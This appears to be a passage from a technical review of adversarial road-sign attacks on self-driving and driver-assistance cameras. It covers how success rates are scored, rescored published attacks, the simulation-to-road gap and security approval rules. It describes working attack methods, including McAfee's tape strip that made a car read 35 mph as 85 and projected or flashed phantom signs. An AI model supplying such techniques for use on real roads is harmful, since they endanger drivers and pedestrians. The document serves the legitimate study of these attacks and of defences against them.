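The figures of 51.2 and 99.2 percent in the 80 percent example assume that failures in the three segments are independent. Without that assumption, a hiding attack could succeed in anywhere from 40 to 80 percent of encounters. It fails in 20 percent of encounters in each segment, so it succeeds in 80 percent if those failures always happen in the same encounters and in 40 percent if they never coincide. By the same reasoning, an appearing attack could succeed in 80 to 100 percent of encounters. Positive dependence between segments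 moves both figures towards 80. A tester can avoid assuming independence by recording complete approaches and counting how many contain a detection long enough to be memorised.

The formula's second assumption is that the detector either misses the sign in every frame of a segment or finds it in every frame. It therefore treats an 80 percent success rate per frame as an 80 percent chance of success over the whole segment. At 20 images a second, a one-second segment has 20 frames. If the frames were independent and a single detection were enough for the car to memorise the sign, the attack would succeed in only 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, of segments. If the frames were independent but the car needed 20 detections in a row, the attack would almost always succeed.

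Nobody outside the companies knows the exact memorisation rule, and the scores are sensitive to it. With the RP2 measurements described below and a speed of 35 mph, the formula gives a hiding rate of about 20 percent if memorisation takes one second and 4 percent if it takes half a second. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over 20 values of the memorisation time t, from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

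### Older attacks rescored

Wang and colleagues rescored several older attacks using printed stop signs outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. The table gives success rates in percent. "Transferred" is the average over six other detectors.

| Attack | Detector | Per frame | Per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | Its own | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, hiding | Its own | 87.1 | 45.1 |
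| Jia and colleagues, hiding | Its own | 47.5 | 5.2 |
| RP2, hiding | Transferred | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, hiding | Transferred | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Jia and colleagues, hiding | Transferred | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, appearing | Its own | 29.1 | 87.6 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, appearing | Transferred | 31.7 | 64.2 |

Scoring attacks per encounter instead of per frame reverses some of the rankings. On its own detector, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* was three times as successful per frame as the same paper's appearing attack, but only about half as successful per encounter. RP2 did better per frame on its own detector than when transferred, but worse per encounter. This is because on its own detector it almost stopped working between 5 and 10 metres, and one such gap is enough for the car to memorise the sign.

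Whether success is measured per frame or per encounter affects how much better a new attack design appears. The nested pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* raised RP2's success as an appearing attack from 67.6 to 82.8 percent of frames. Per encounter, the rate rose only from 98.2 to 100 percent, because the simpler pattern already worked at some point during almost every approach.

Another problem with RP2's 56.8 percent is that the same detector, YOLO v2, also missed unaltered stop signs. The 2023 study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, which reported the measurements, also recorded how often this happened.

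| Distance | Normal sign missed, % | RP2 sign missed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 0 | 41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7 | 23.8 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| 20–25 m | 100 | 99.9 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 |

YOLO v2 could not detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres, so every miss there counted as a success for the attack even though the pattern had no effect. Averaged in the same way, the miss rate for the normal sign is 49.6 percent, only 7 percentage points below RP2's. The pattern made a difference only within 10 metres, where a car at 35 mph could no longer stop in time. The encounter score is less misleading because it is zero for the normal sign, but it still counts misses between 10 and 20 metres that would have happened without the attack.

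The average encounter rate for transferred hiding attacks, 12.6 percent, is much closer to the 6.67 percent measured on production cars than the average frame rate of 39.1 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory is a major reason the attacks failed on real cars. The result fits that explanation, but the two figures were measured at different speeds and on different detectors, and one of the four cars had no such memory. Commercial networks may also be harder to fool.

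The formula predicts high success rates for appearing attacks on cars with memory. Consistent with this, Ma, Wang and colleagues reported that DiffSign's false signs appeared on the displays of two production cars in 97 percent of passes.

### Maps, other sensors and planning rules

Even a sign that the car has detected and memorised may not change how it drives, because the car can check it against a map, other sensors or rules about what is plausible. When researchers fooled a Mobileye camera in 2020, the company replied that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" and would also use crowd-sourced maps (Fortune, 2020).

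How much a map helps depends on how the car resolves disagreements between the map and the camera, and no single rule protects equally well against attacks that hide real signs and attacks that create false ones. Suppose a hiding attack makes the camera miss a stop sign in half of encounters, and the map independently omits 4 percent of stop signs. A car that stops when either the camera or the map reports a sign would run only 2 percent of the attacked signs, but the map could not prevent a false stop, because the camera's report would be enough. A car that stops only when both agree would ignore almost every false sign, but it would run 52 percent of the attacked real ones and every new stop sign not yet on the map.

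In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, however, gives the shortest display that worked as 0.42 seconds for Tesla and 0.125 seconds for a Mobileye system. The Tesla, an earlier model, had radar as well as cameras, but Nassi explained that Tesla took a "better safe than sorry" approach and trusted the camera alone when it showed a sign or obstacle, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*.

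His team proposed an extra check in which several networks each examine a different aspect of the image and vote on whether the sign is real. The voting across frames described earlier would also block the shortest flashes.

Rules about plausible values catch some errors. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers projected speed limit signs for a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera system installed in a Renault Captur. The system ignored limits of 1, 7, 27, 43 and 200, and displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70 and 88 as 80, so it seems to have matched its readings to a list of real limits. But checking against a list cannot catch a false sign with an ordinary number. When the researchers projected a 90 km/h sign from a drone on a city street with a 30 km/h limit, the system displayed 90. Checking the reading against a map with the usual limit for that street could have caught the error.

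Extra sensors and detailed maps do not guarantee a correct decision at temporary roadworks either. According to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a Waymo taxi drove through a line of cones into a construction zone on Highway 101 in California in May 2026, and its passenger said it "sped up straight away". Nobody had altered the cones to deceive the car. In June 2026, Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway* (2026) covered a recall over the failure to recognise closed motorways. A permanent map is little help with such closures because, like temporary signs, they are not marked on it.

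A car can also recognise a sign correctly and still respond wrongly. The Drive reports that unusually large stop signs made Teslas stop too early. The cars may estimate distance from a sign's apparent size. If the calculation uses a width of 75 cm for every stop sign, a 90 cm sign 30 metres away will seem to be only 25 metres away. Tesla also recalled 54,000 cars because their driving software rolled through stop signs. Better sign recognition would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the planning rules.

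### McAfee's strip of tape

The best-known case of an altered sign changing a production car's speed comes from the security company McAfee, which published its tests in February 2020 after 18 months of work. The researchers first used a webcam and their own classifier to design stickers that made the classifier misread speed limit signs. They then tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system, on signs with stickers. The Model X displayed a limit of 85 mph for a 35 mph sign with four stickers on it.

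McAfee's researchers removed stickers one by one to see how few were needed. A single strip of black tape about five centimetres long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough. They found the final design by trial and error on the car itself, so they did not need access to the camera's network. The altered sign also resembles an ordinary forgery, since the tape makes the 3 look more like an 8. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but it did not report a test of whether drivers read it as 35 or 85.

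To test whether the error would affect driving, the researchers used a Tesla feature that set the cruise control to the detected speed limit. When the driver double-tapped the control lever after the misreading, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked for safety well before it reached that speed. The error had passed from the camera to the display, then to the target speed and the motor, and no map or plausibility rule stopped the 50 mph jump.

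The result occurred only with the first version of the cruise control feature, and only when the driver engaged it at the right moment. It did not occur in a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, though McAfee describes that test as very limited. Although Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, as CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* points out, cars stay on the road for many years. McAfee told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019, and neither said it planned to fix the existing system.

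### Incidents on public roads

There seems to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial sign against strangers' cars on an ordinary road. The drone projection in *MobilBye* took place on city streets, but the researchers aimed it at their own car. The lack of records is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a driver who missed a stop sign might just look careless, and a projected or flashed sign leaves nothing for investigators to find.

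Accidental errors are easier to find, and several resemble appearing attacks. In 2020, a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign and stopped. Nobody was hurt, according to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). The following year, Andy Weedman found that his Model 3 kept braking at the same place on an empty road. The cause was a picture of a stop sign on a billboard about stopping for school buses, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. Futurism reports that the car slows from 35 mph to a full stop in his video. The AI Incident Database also has reports of Teslas mistaking the sun for a red light and reacting to traffic lights on the back of a lorry.

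These cases fit the prediction that false signs affect cars more readily than hidden ones, but they are a biased sample. A car that stops for no reason is strange enough to film. If a car misses a real stop sign, an attentive driver brakes and may not think to report it.

People who want to disrupt driverless cars have found simpler methods than altering road signs. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Denver police believe that one man has interfered with Waymo taxis about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026. He stops his car in front of a taxi, puts traffic cones around it and throws eggs. The taxi stays still because its software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The district attorney's office declined to bring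 charges because it found no damage.

The cones are genuine and the taxi recognises them correctly, so a more robust detector would make no difference. Like the written commands described earlier, the cones work because the car cannot tell whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to give it. The Denver case also shows that some people will repeatedly interfere with driverless cars, which matters when estimating how likely attacks on signs would be if they became as easy as putting down a cone.

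## How well simulated results match real roads

Most tests in which a car ran an altered stop sign or braked for a false one took place in a simulator. The difference between simulated results and what happens on a real road is called the sim-to-real gap. A simulator can exaggerate how well an attack works by showing a pattern more sharply than any printer or camera could, or understate it by leaving out the physical effect that the attack depends on.

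### Valid for what purpose?

No simulator matches reality in every respect, so whether one is valid depends on what the tester wants to learn. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines validation as working out how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool".

Suppose an altered stop sign makes detector A miss the sign on 60 percent of simulated approaches and detector B on 40 percent, while the rates on real roads are 30 and 20 percent. The simulator is valid for ranking the detectors by robustness, but not for estimating their failure rates. If the real rates were 20 and 30 percent, it would be valid for neither. It might still help a tester choose which patterns to print, as long as patterns that cause more misses in simulation also tend to cause more on the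 road.

The tester also has to compare the right quantity, since a simulator could give the correct share of frames in which the detector misses the sign but the wrong braking result.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The table lists the main differences for altered signs. The last column gives the likely effect on the results if the simulator leaves the difference out.

| Difference | What happens on the road | How the attack looks in simulation |
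|---|---|---|
| Printed colour | The printer shifts some colours and cannot produce others | Stronger |
| Reflective material | At night the sign sends headlight back to the car, while an ordinary sticker stays dark | Weaker for dark stickers, stronger for paper posters of false signs |
| Lens and sensor noise | Blur and speckle hide fine detail | Stronger for fine patterns, often weaker for bold ones that hide a sign |
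| Image processing | The camera adjusts exposure and colour, sharpens edges and compresses the picture | Usually stronger, but weaker if the attack exploits the processing |
| Motion blur | A moving, vibrating camera smears the sign | Same as for noise |
| Weather | Rain, fog and low sun reduce contrast | Stronger for patterns that need a clear view, often weaker for hiding attacks |
| Missing sign designs | The car meets signs that the simulator does not contain | No result, so the overall risk looks smaller |

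Several differences between simulation and real roads can either weaken or strengthen an attack, because they degrade the sign as well as the pattern on it. Blur may wipe out a finely detailed sticker, but it also makes the stop sign harder to detect, so a few bold stripes may then be enough to hide it. A tester can separate the two effects by applying the same blur to an unaltered copy of the sign.

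*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reported that attacks were weaker on physical robots than on simulated ones, and its explanations included noise and motion blur. The physical scenes also had more clutter and stronger perspective distortion. Attackers can allow for some of these differences when they design a patch. *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on driving systems that use multimodal language models, penalises unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

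Some attacks would have a success rate of zero in a simulator that is too simple. GhostStripe's LEDs have an effect only if the simulated camera records images row by row, and an infrared torch has an effect only if the simulator models infrared light. Simulators can also introduce flaws, as Wong and colleagues found when CARLA's daylight bleached their patches.

### From a screen to a test track

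In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, tested altered signs first as digital images and then on a moving production car. They had no access to the car's sign-reading network, so they designed patterns on their own classifiers, trained on German speed limit signs, and hoped that some would also fool the car. They changed the signs only in shades of grey, because coloured spots would stand out on a sign with black digits on white.

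The researchers expected fewer than 5 percent of the designs to fool the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been slow and expensive. So they first showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to the side. They then ran a different classifier on the photographs. Each design's score was the share of views in which this classifier misread the altered sign, counting only views in which it read the normal sign correctly.

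About 100 designs scored above 0.9. The researchers narrowed these down to a few dozen, then chose the final signs by hand, considering how visible the changes were. They printed the signs at full size and put them up among normal signs on a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in changing daylight, while the researchers recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network.

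About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The result shows that a pattern designed on one network can still mislead a commercial system after printing, in daylight and in motion. But the 40 percent applies only to designs that had passed several rounds of selection. If 40 percent of the hundred high-scoring designs had worked and all the others had failed, the car would have misread about 40 of the 1,500 designs, or just under 3 percent. Selection probably also explains part of why the rate is higher than the 6.67 percent that Wang and colleagues measured with published attacks on four cars.

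The figure also depends on how the researchers classified the car's reactions. When the car did not react to an altered sign, they counted the attack as a failure because they considered ignoring such a sign a valid defence. In a test of hiding attacks, the same result would count as a success if the car normally noticed the unaltered sign. Some signs made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, and the researchers counted these as successful attacks.

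Morgulis and colleagues printed only high-scoring designs, so their test does not show how well the screen predicted results on the track. They would have had to print some low-scoring designs for comparison. If 40 percent of those had also fooled the car, the screen would have been useless for choosing between designs.

### A poster on a real street

A 2021 study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found a much larger loss outdoors. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues studied networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, building and so on. They pasted patches onto real driving photographs, then put patches on billboards in the CARLA simulator, and finally printed a poster. They designed new patches for each stage's images.

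The researchers' score divides the area where the predicted and true labels overlap by the total area they cover, averaged over the types of object. The table shows how many points out of 100 the optimised patch took off this score, compared with a random pattern. They made the "averaged" patches using expectation over transformation, with random changes that included position, size and image noise. The CARLA figures are means over three billboards.

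| Network | Photographs, not averaged | Photographs, averaged | CARLA, not averaged | CARLA, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

When pasted onto photographs, patches designed without averaging were more harmful to every network than patches designed with it, but they had almost no effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A tester who used only pasted patches would have picked the wrong design as the greater threat. The drop in effect from photographs to CARLA is harder to interpret, because the researchers had retrained the networks on CARLA images and the patches took up a different share of the picture.

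For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a car in their own city, used them to design a patch against ICNet, and printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster. Unlike a random poster, it changed the labels over a sizeable area around it, but it did not affect distant parts of the scene. The effect weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. They concluded that the attacks were "notably less effective in the real world" and questioned their practical relevance. In a follow-up, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues again found that the effect was often confined to the area around the patch.

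The outdoor result does not measure the gap between CARLA and the road. The researchers designed the poster using real photographs, and it had about a fourteenth of the simulated billboard's area, so a weaker effect was likely even without such a gap. They describe the outdoor results as preliminary and mention practical obstacles, such as finding a street corner without dangerous traffic and paying for a large, high-resolution print.

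The finding is also less reassuring for road signs than for billboards. An effect that stays near a billboard does little harm, but a sticker on a stop sign can be dangerous just by changing the network's output for that sign.

### Matching real and simulated views

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulated and real results is to photograph a printed pattern from many positions and simulate the same views. Yuan and Zhang did this for their reconstructed scenes, with about 305 photographs of each of seven objects. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the printed patch, their simulation (AdvScene) and a patch pasted onto the picture and stretched to fit the view.

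| Distance | Angle | Printed | AdvScene | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
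| All views | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

Yuan and Zhang report overall agreement of 99.3 percent, which is 100 minus the difference between the average success rates. Larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in those averages. Beyond three metres, AdvScene overstated the success rate by 15 to 17 points, probably because the object covered fewer pixels and small errors in the reconstruction mattered more. Pasting exaggerated the attack at steep angles close up but understated it beyond three metres, so no single correction factor would make its results accurate.

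Similar success rates also don't prove that the simulation gets individual views right. If an attack succeeds in 45.3 percent of photographs and 46.0 percent of matching renderings, the results could still differ for as many as 91 percent of the pairs. A stricter comparison would count the pairs in which the photograph and the rendering give the same result.

Matched comparisons of this kind seem rare. More often, researchers design a pattern digitally, print it and report whether it still works. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch designed in simulation that, once printed, made a network label a real cylinder as a cube. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates after printing and in real scenes, in contrast to the outdoor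 poster's weak results. These results show that a digitally designed attack can work in the physical world, but not that the simulator predicted how often it would work.

In many physical tests, the camera is also much closer to the sign than a car would be when making a driving decision. Ji and colleagues photographed their A4 prints in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so at 1.5 metres it looks as wide as a 60 cm sign at about 4.3 metres. The success rate of close to 80 percent therefore applies to the last moments before a car passes the sign.

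Simulators may also understate attacks designed for the real world. In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) printed a T-shirt that made a detector identify the man wearing it as a bird. When they transferred the pattern to a pedestrian in CARLA, it worked only from a limited set of camera positions. A new pattern designed in CARLA worked from farther away. Testers who copy published patterns into CARLA can therefore expect some of them to fail.

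### How regulators judge a simulator

Regulators face the same problem when a carmaker submits simulated tests of automated driving. Under the European rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. The assessment covers five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in question. In outline, the manufacturer takes these steps:

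1. It describes the simulator, the purpose of the tests, the assumptions behind the models and their known limits.
2. It checks the software for coding and numerical errors, and identifies the inputs that affect the results most.
3. It compares simulated and real results in a list of scenarios, using measures such as the detection rate or the moment when braking begins.
4. It justifies the difference it will tolerate between simulation and reality.
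5. It estimates the uncertainty of the results and adds safety margins where necessary.
6. It documents all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority.

The authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The outcome is an "envelope", the range of uses in which the simulator may support the vehicle's assessment. The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that produced certification data and be able to repeat exactly any simulation that involves randomness. The fixed seeds of twin datasets already allow this.

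The European Commission has not set a figure for the tolerable difference, so whether a simulator passes depends largely on the tolerance the manufacturer chooses and how it groups the results. With a tolerance of 6 percentage points, AdvScene would pass on its overall average. If the tolerance applied separately to each combination of distance and angle, AdvScene would pass in all six groups within three metres and fail in both groups beyond. The envelope would then end at three metres, far short of the distance at which a car has to start braking. Yuan and Zhang drew a similar conclusion and based their main findings on short and medium distances.

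The credibility rules do not mention attacks. A manufacturer could validate its camera model by showing that detection rates match for ordinary signs, but this would not establish that they match for adversarial ones. Adversarial signs are optimised to lower a perception model's score, and the optimisation can exploit small peculiarities of the simulated image that do not affect the detection of ordinary signs. Manufacturers would therefore also need to compare simulated and real results for printed adversarial signs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for automated valet parking to the rules but did not change the credibility assessment.

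The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has taken a similar approach. In July 2024, its experts received a proposal to turn UN guidelines on automated driving into provisions on the credibility of virtual tests, according to *ADS* (2024), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. In June 2026, the forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which requires manufacturers to ensure that virtual test tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

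Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that both texts rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on other evidence, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This evidence includes the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Similar credibility principles apply to driver assistance in cars with a human driver under UN Regulation 171 (published on EUR-Lex).

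### The PRISSMA trials

The French project PRISSMA, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, explored how simulated tests could support the approval of automated vehicles. The project's deliverable 2.9, *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report* by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, describes five trials.

The first trial concerned an automated service for bus stations. The team built a digital model of the Satory test track and gave a virtual Renault Zoe the same sensor layout as a real one to compare perception in matching real and virtual scenes. The software tested included a YOLOv5 detector and a lane detector. In the second trial, the car-parts maker Valeo simulated urban driving. Two others compared real tests with vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real car responds to simulated surroundings. The fifth combined simulation with PAVIN, a facility that produces artificial fog and rain.

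The project also developed a method for scoring the realism of synthetic images. It combines several criteria into one score and flags conflicts between them. For some images, the team used neural networks to add fog or make the simulator's output look more like a photograph. In tests of altered signs, such processing might also change the sticker, so a tester would have to check that its pattern is unchanged.

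The report's headings name bad weather and similar adverse conditions, but not attacks or altered signs. The trials showed ways to set up paired real and virtual tests, which a study of altered signs would also need, but they seem to offer no direct evidence of how well a simulator predicts the effect of an attack.

### Checking failures and checking passes

When a simulated car misreads an altered sign, the tester can print the sign, put it up on a closed track and drive a real car past it. If the real car also misreads the sign, the failure is real, however crude the simulator was. If it reads the sign correctly, the tester has lost only a print and some track time, although the failure might still occur in different light or at another speed.

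A pass is much harder to check because it is a claim about every alteration an attacker might try. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white squares allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A computer testing a million patterns per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to test them all on one sign, at one distance and in one lighting condition.

If a simulated car correctly reads a sign with each of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns, its failure rate for such patterns is probably below 0.3 percent (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials). But this estimate applies only to the simulated car, and attackers don't choose patterns at random.

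Testers can at least estimate what share of the patterns that fail to fool the simulated car would fool the real one. They would print a random sample of these patterns and try them on the real car. If none of 60 prints fooled it, the share would probably be below 5 percent. The Harman team's low-scoring designs would have suited this check.

The direction of the sim-to-real gap matters as well as its size. A tester whose simulator exaggerates attacks will print some signs that don't fool the car, but if the simulator understates attacks, a dangerous sign may never be tested on the track. For example, a simulator that models only visible light would miss every infrared attack, no matter how many times it was run.

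## What vehicle approval rules require on security

As of December 2026, no approval rule in the European Union, the United States or China appears to require manufacturers to test cars on adversarial signs. The main international rule on vehicle security leaves it to manufacturers to identify the relevant risks. Europe's approval test for reading speed limits uses ordinary signs.

### Three kinds of certification

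People use the word "certification" for three procedures. In type approval, an authority examines documents and a sample vehicle before a model goes on sale. In a process audit, the authority checks whether the company has a working method for finding and fixing security problems. In a product evaluation, a laboratory checks one component against fixed requirements, as with the chips in bank cards.

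| Procedure | Example for vehicles | What a pass shows about altered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Security approval of a car model | The maker has dealt with the sign risks it identified, if any |
| Process audit | Certificate for a maker's security management | The maker has a method that could identify such risks |
| Product evaluation | EU approval of a speed-assistance unit | The unit reads ordinary speed limits well enough |

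Vehicle security rules rely mainly on audits and type approval rather than product evaluations. Robust accuracy measured on twin datasets would fit most easily into a product evaluation, because it describes one perception model and could have a pass mark. The rules may change because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom presented a plan in April 2026 to approve electronic components separately.

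### UN Regulation 155

The central text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum for vehicle regulations. The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. It combines an audit with a type approval:

1. The manufacturer shows an approval authority that it has a cyber security management system, meaning a set of processes for finding, rating and treating risks from development until the last car is off the road. The authority issues a certificate, valid for up to three years.
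2. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer identifies the critical parts, carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and adds countermeasures in proportion to the risks.
3. The manufacturer tests whether the countermeasures work.
4. The authority, or a test organisation acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the countermeasures on a vehicle. It concentrates on the risks that the assessment rated as high.
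5. After approval, the manufacturer watches for new attacks and reports at least once a year on whether its countermeasures are still effective.

National authorities keep the audit and the vehicle approval separate. For example, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), from Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility, sets out a procedure for each. In 2026, five countries including France and Germany proposed requiring the same authority to issue both the certificate and the approval. Industry associations objected that a manufacturer using several authorities would then need two or three approvals of the same management system, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

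The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, if the manufacturer did not test its countermeasures sufficiently, or if the manufacturer supplied too little information. But the vehicle tests in step 4 check that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. If the manufacturer never considered altered signs, it will have documented no measures against them, and the authority will have none to sample.

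The regulation also sets no numerical pass mark. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and must upload them to a shared UN database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them, and other authorities can comment. An authority could therefore set a minimum robust accuracy for sign recognition without waiting for an amendment, though it would have to explain its method to the others.

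### Does Annex 5 cover what the camera sees?

Annex 5 lists the threats that every manufacturer must consider. It has nearly 70 numbered examples under seven headings, from dishonest staff at a data centre to infected USB sticks. None mentions cameras, road signs or adversarial examples. The table shows the four closest entries and the countermeasures the annex assigns to them.

| Entry | Threat | Countermeasure |
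|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Fake messages, for example from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 32.1 | Manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet beside a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

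The wording of entry 6.1 fits an altered sign quite well, but the entry is listed under communication channels, and its countermeasure is of no use here because a painted metal plate carries no digital signature for a car to verify. The magnet in entry 32.1 is the best analogy, since both a magnet and a sticker can mislead a car through its sensors without breaking into any software. But the magnet acts on a part of the car, whereas the sticker is at the roadside and the camera records it accurately. Controlling access to the car would not stop either the sticker or an infrared torch.

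The annex's most suitable countermeasure against altered signs is comparing data from different sources. The annex suggests this for a different threat, people who falsify a car's records, such as its mileage, but a car that checks its camera against a map does much the same.

A 2024 amendment was meant to improve the examples of fake messages, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021), but the current wording still lists only messages. The annex can be expanded, and in April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed additions on attacks that reach automated vehicles through the companies operating them, because the regulation covers a manufacturer's suppliers but not its customers.

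The list is also only a minimum. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires manufacturers to consider the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and paragraph 7.3.4 requires another suitable countermeasure where the listed one doesn't fit. A manufacturer could argue that tape on a stop sign falls outside the regulation, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and the tape doesn't affect any component. But the same definition also covers protection of the vehicle's functions, and the annex lists an effect on safe operation as a possible result of an attack.

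The broader reading of the regulation seems better for a car that brakes or accelerates in response to signs, so the manufacturer should at least assess the risk of altered signs. This would be harder to enforce than the duty to consider a listed threat, because the regulation expressly names failure to consider a threat in Annex 5 as a ground for refusal. An authority that refused approval over altered signs would first have to establish that the risk was relevant.

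### Rating the risk with ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a method of risk assessment. Most manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains on its *Cyber Security and Software Updating* page that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard. The regulation cites the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know, so following it is neither compulsory nor enough for approval.

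In outline, engineers applying the standard's analysis to signs would first identify something worth protecting, such as a correct reading of stop signs, and describe how an attacker could damage it. They would rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, then work out the steps an attacker would take and rate how feasible those are. The two ratings together would give a risk value, and the manufacturer would decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

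The feasibility rating is the weak point for altered signs because the standard allows several ways to determine it. One method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. Another considers only how the attacker gets access, and rates attacks over a network as highly feasible and those that need physical access as very unlikely. The rating for physical access suits attacks that require opening the car and connecting a cable, but an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without touching the car.

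The method used to rate an attack's feasibility can determine whether anyone tests the risk. Suppose a manufacturer scores harm and feasibility from 1 to 4, multiplies them, and treats a result of 8 or more as high. Running a stop sign scores 4 for harm. If the engineers classify the attack as physical and give it 1 for feasibility, the risk is 4. If they instead consider that McAfee's strip of tape cost almost nothing and anyone could copy it, they might give it 3, and the risk is 12. Only the higher score puts altered signs among the risks that the authority's vehicle tests focus on.

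Physical tests could justify either score. Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on four production cars, and the attacks mostly failed, while DiffSign's posters nearly always fooled the two cars they were tested on. A manufacturer that had tested its own sign reader would not have to rely on either study.

### Errors without an attacker

ISO 21448 (2022) is one of two further documents on safety when nothing in the car is broken. It covers hazards that arise because a system's design or sensors are inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera cannot read a sign against low sun. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

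The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but this mainly means misuse by the car's users, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the assistance system usually works. The term does not include sabotage by a stranger, and the standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

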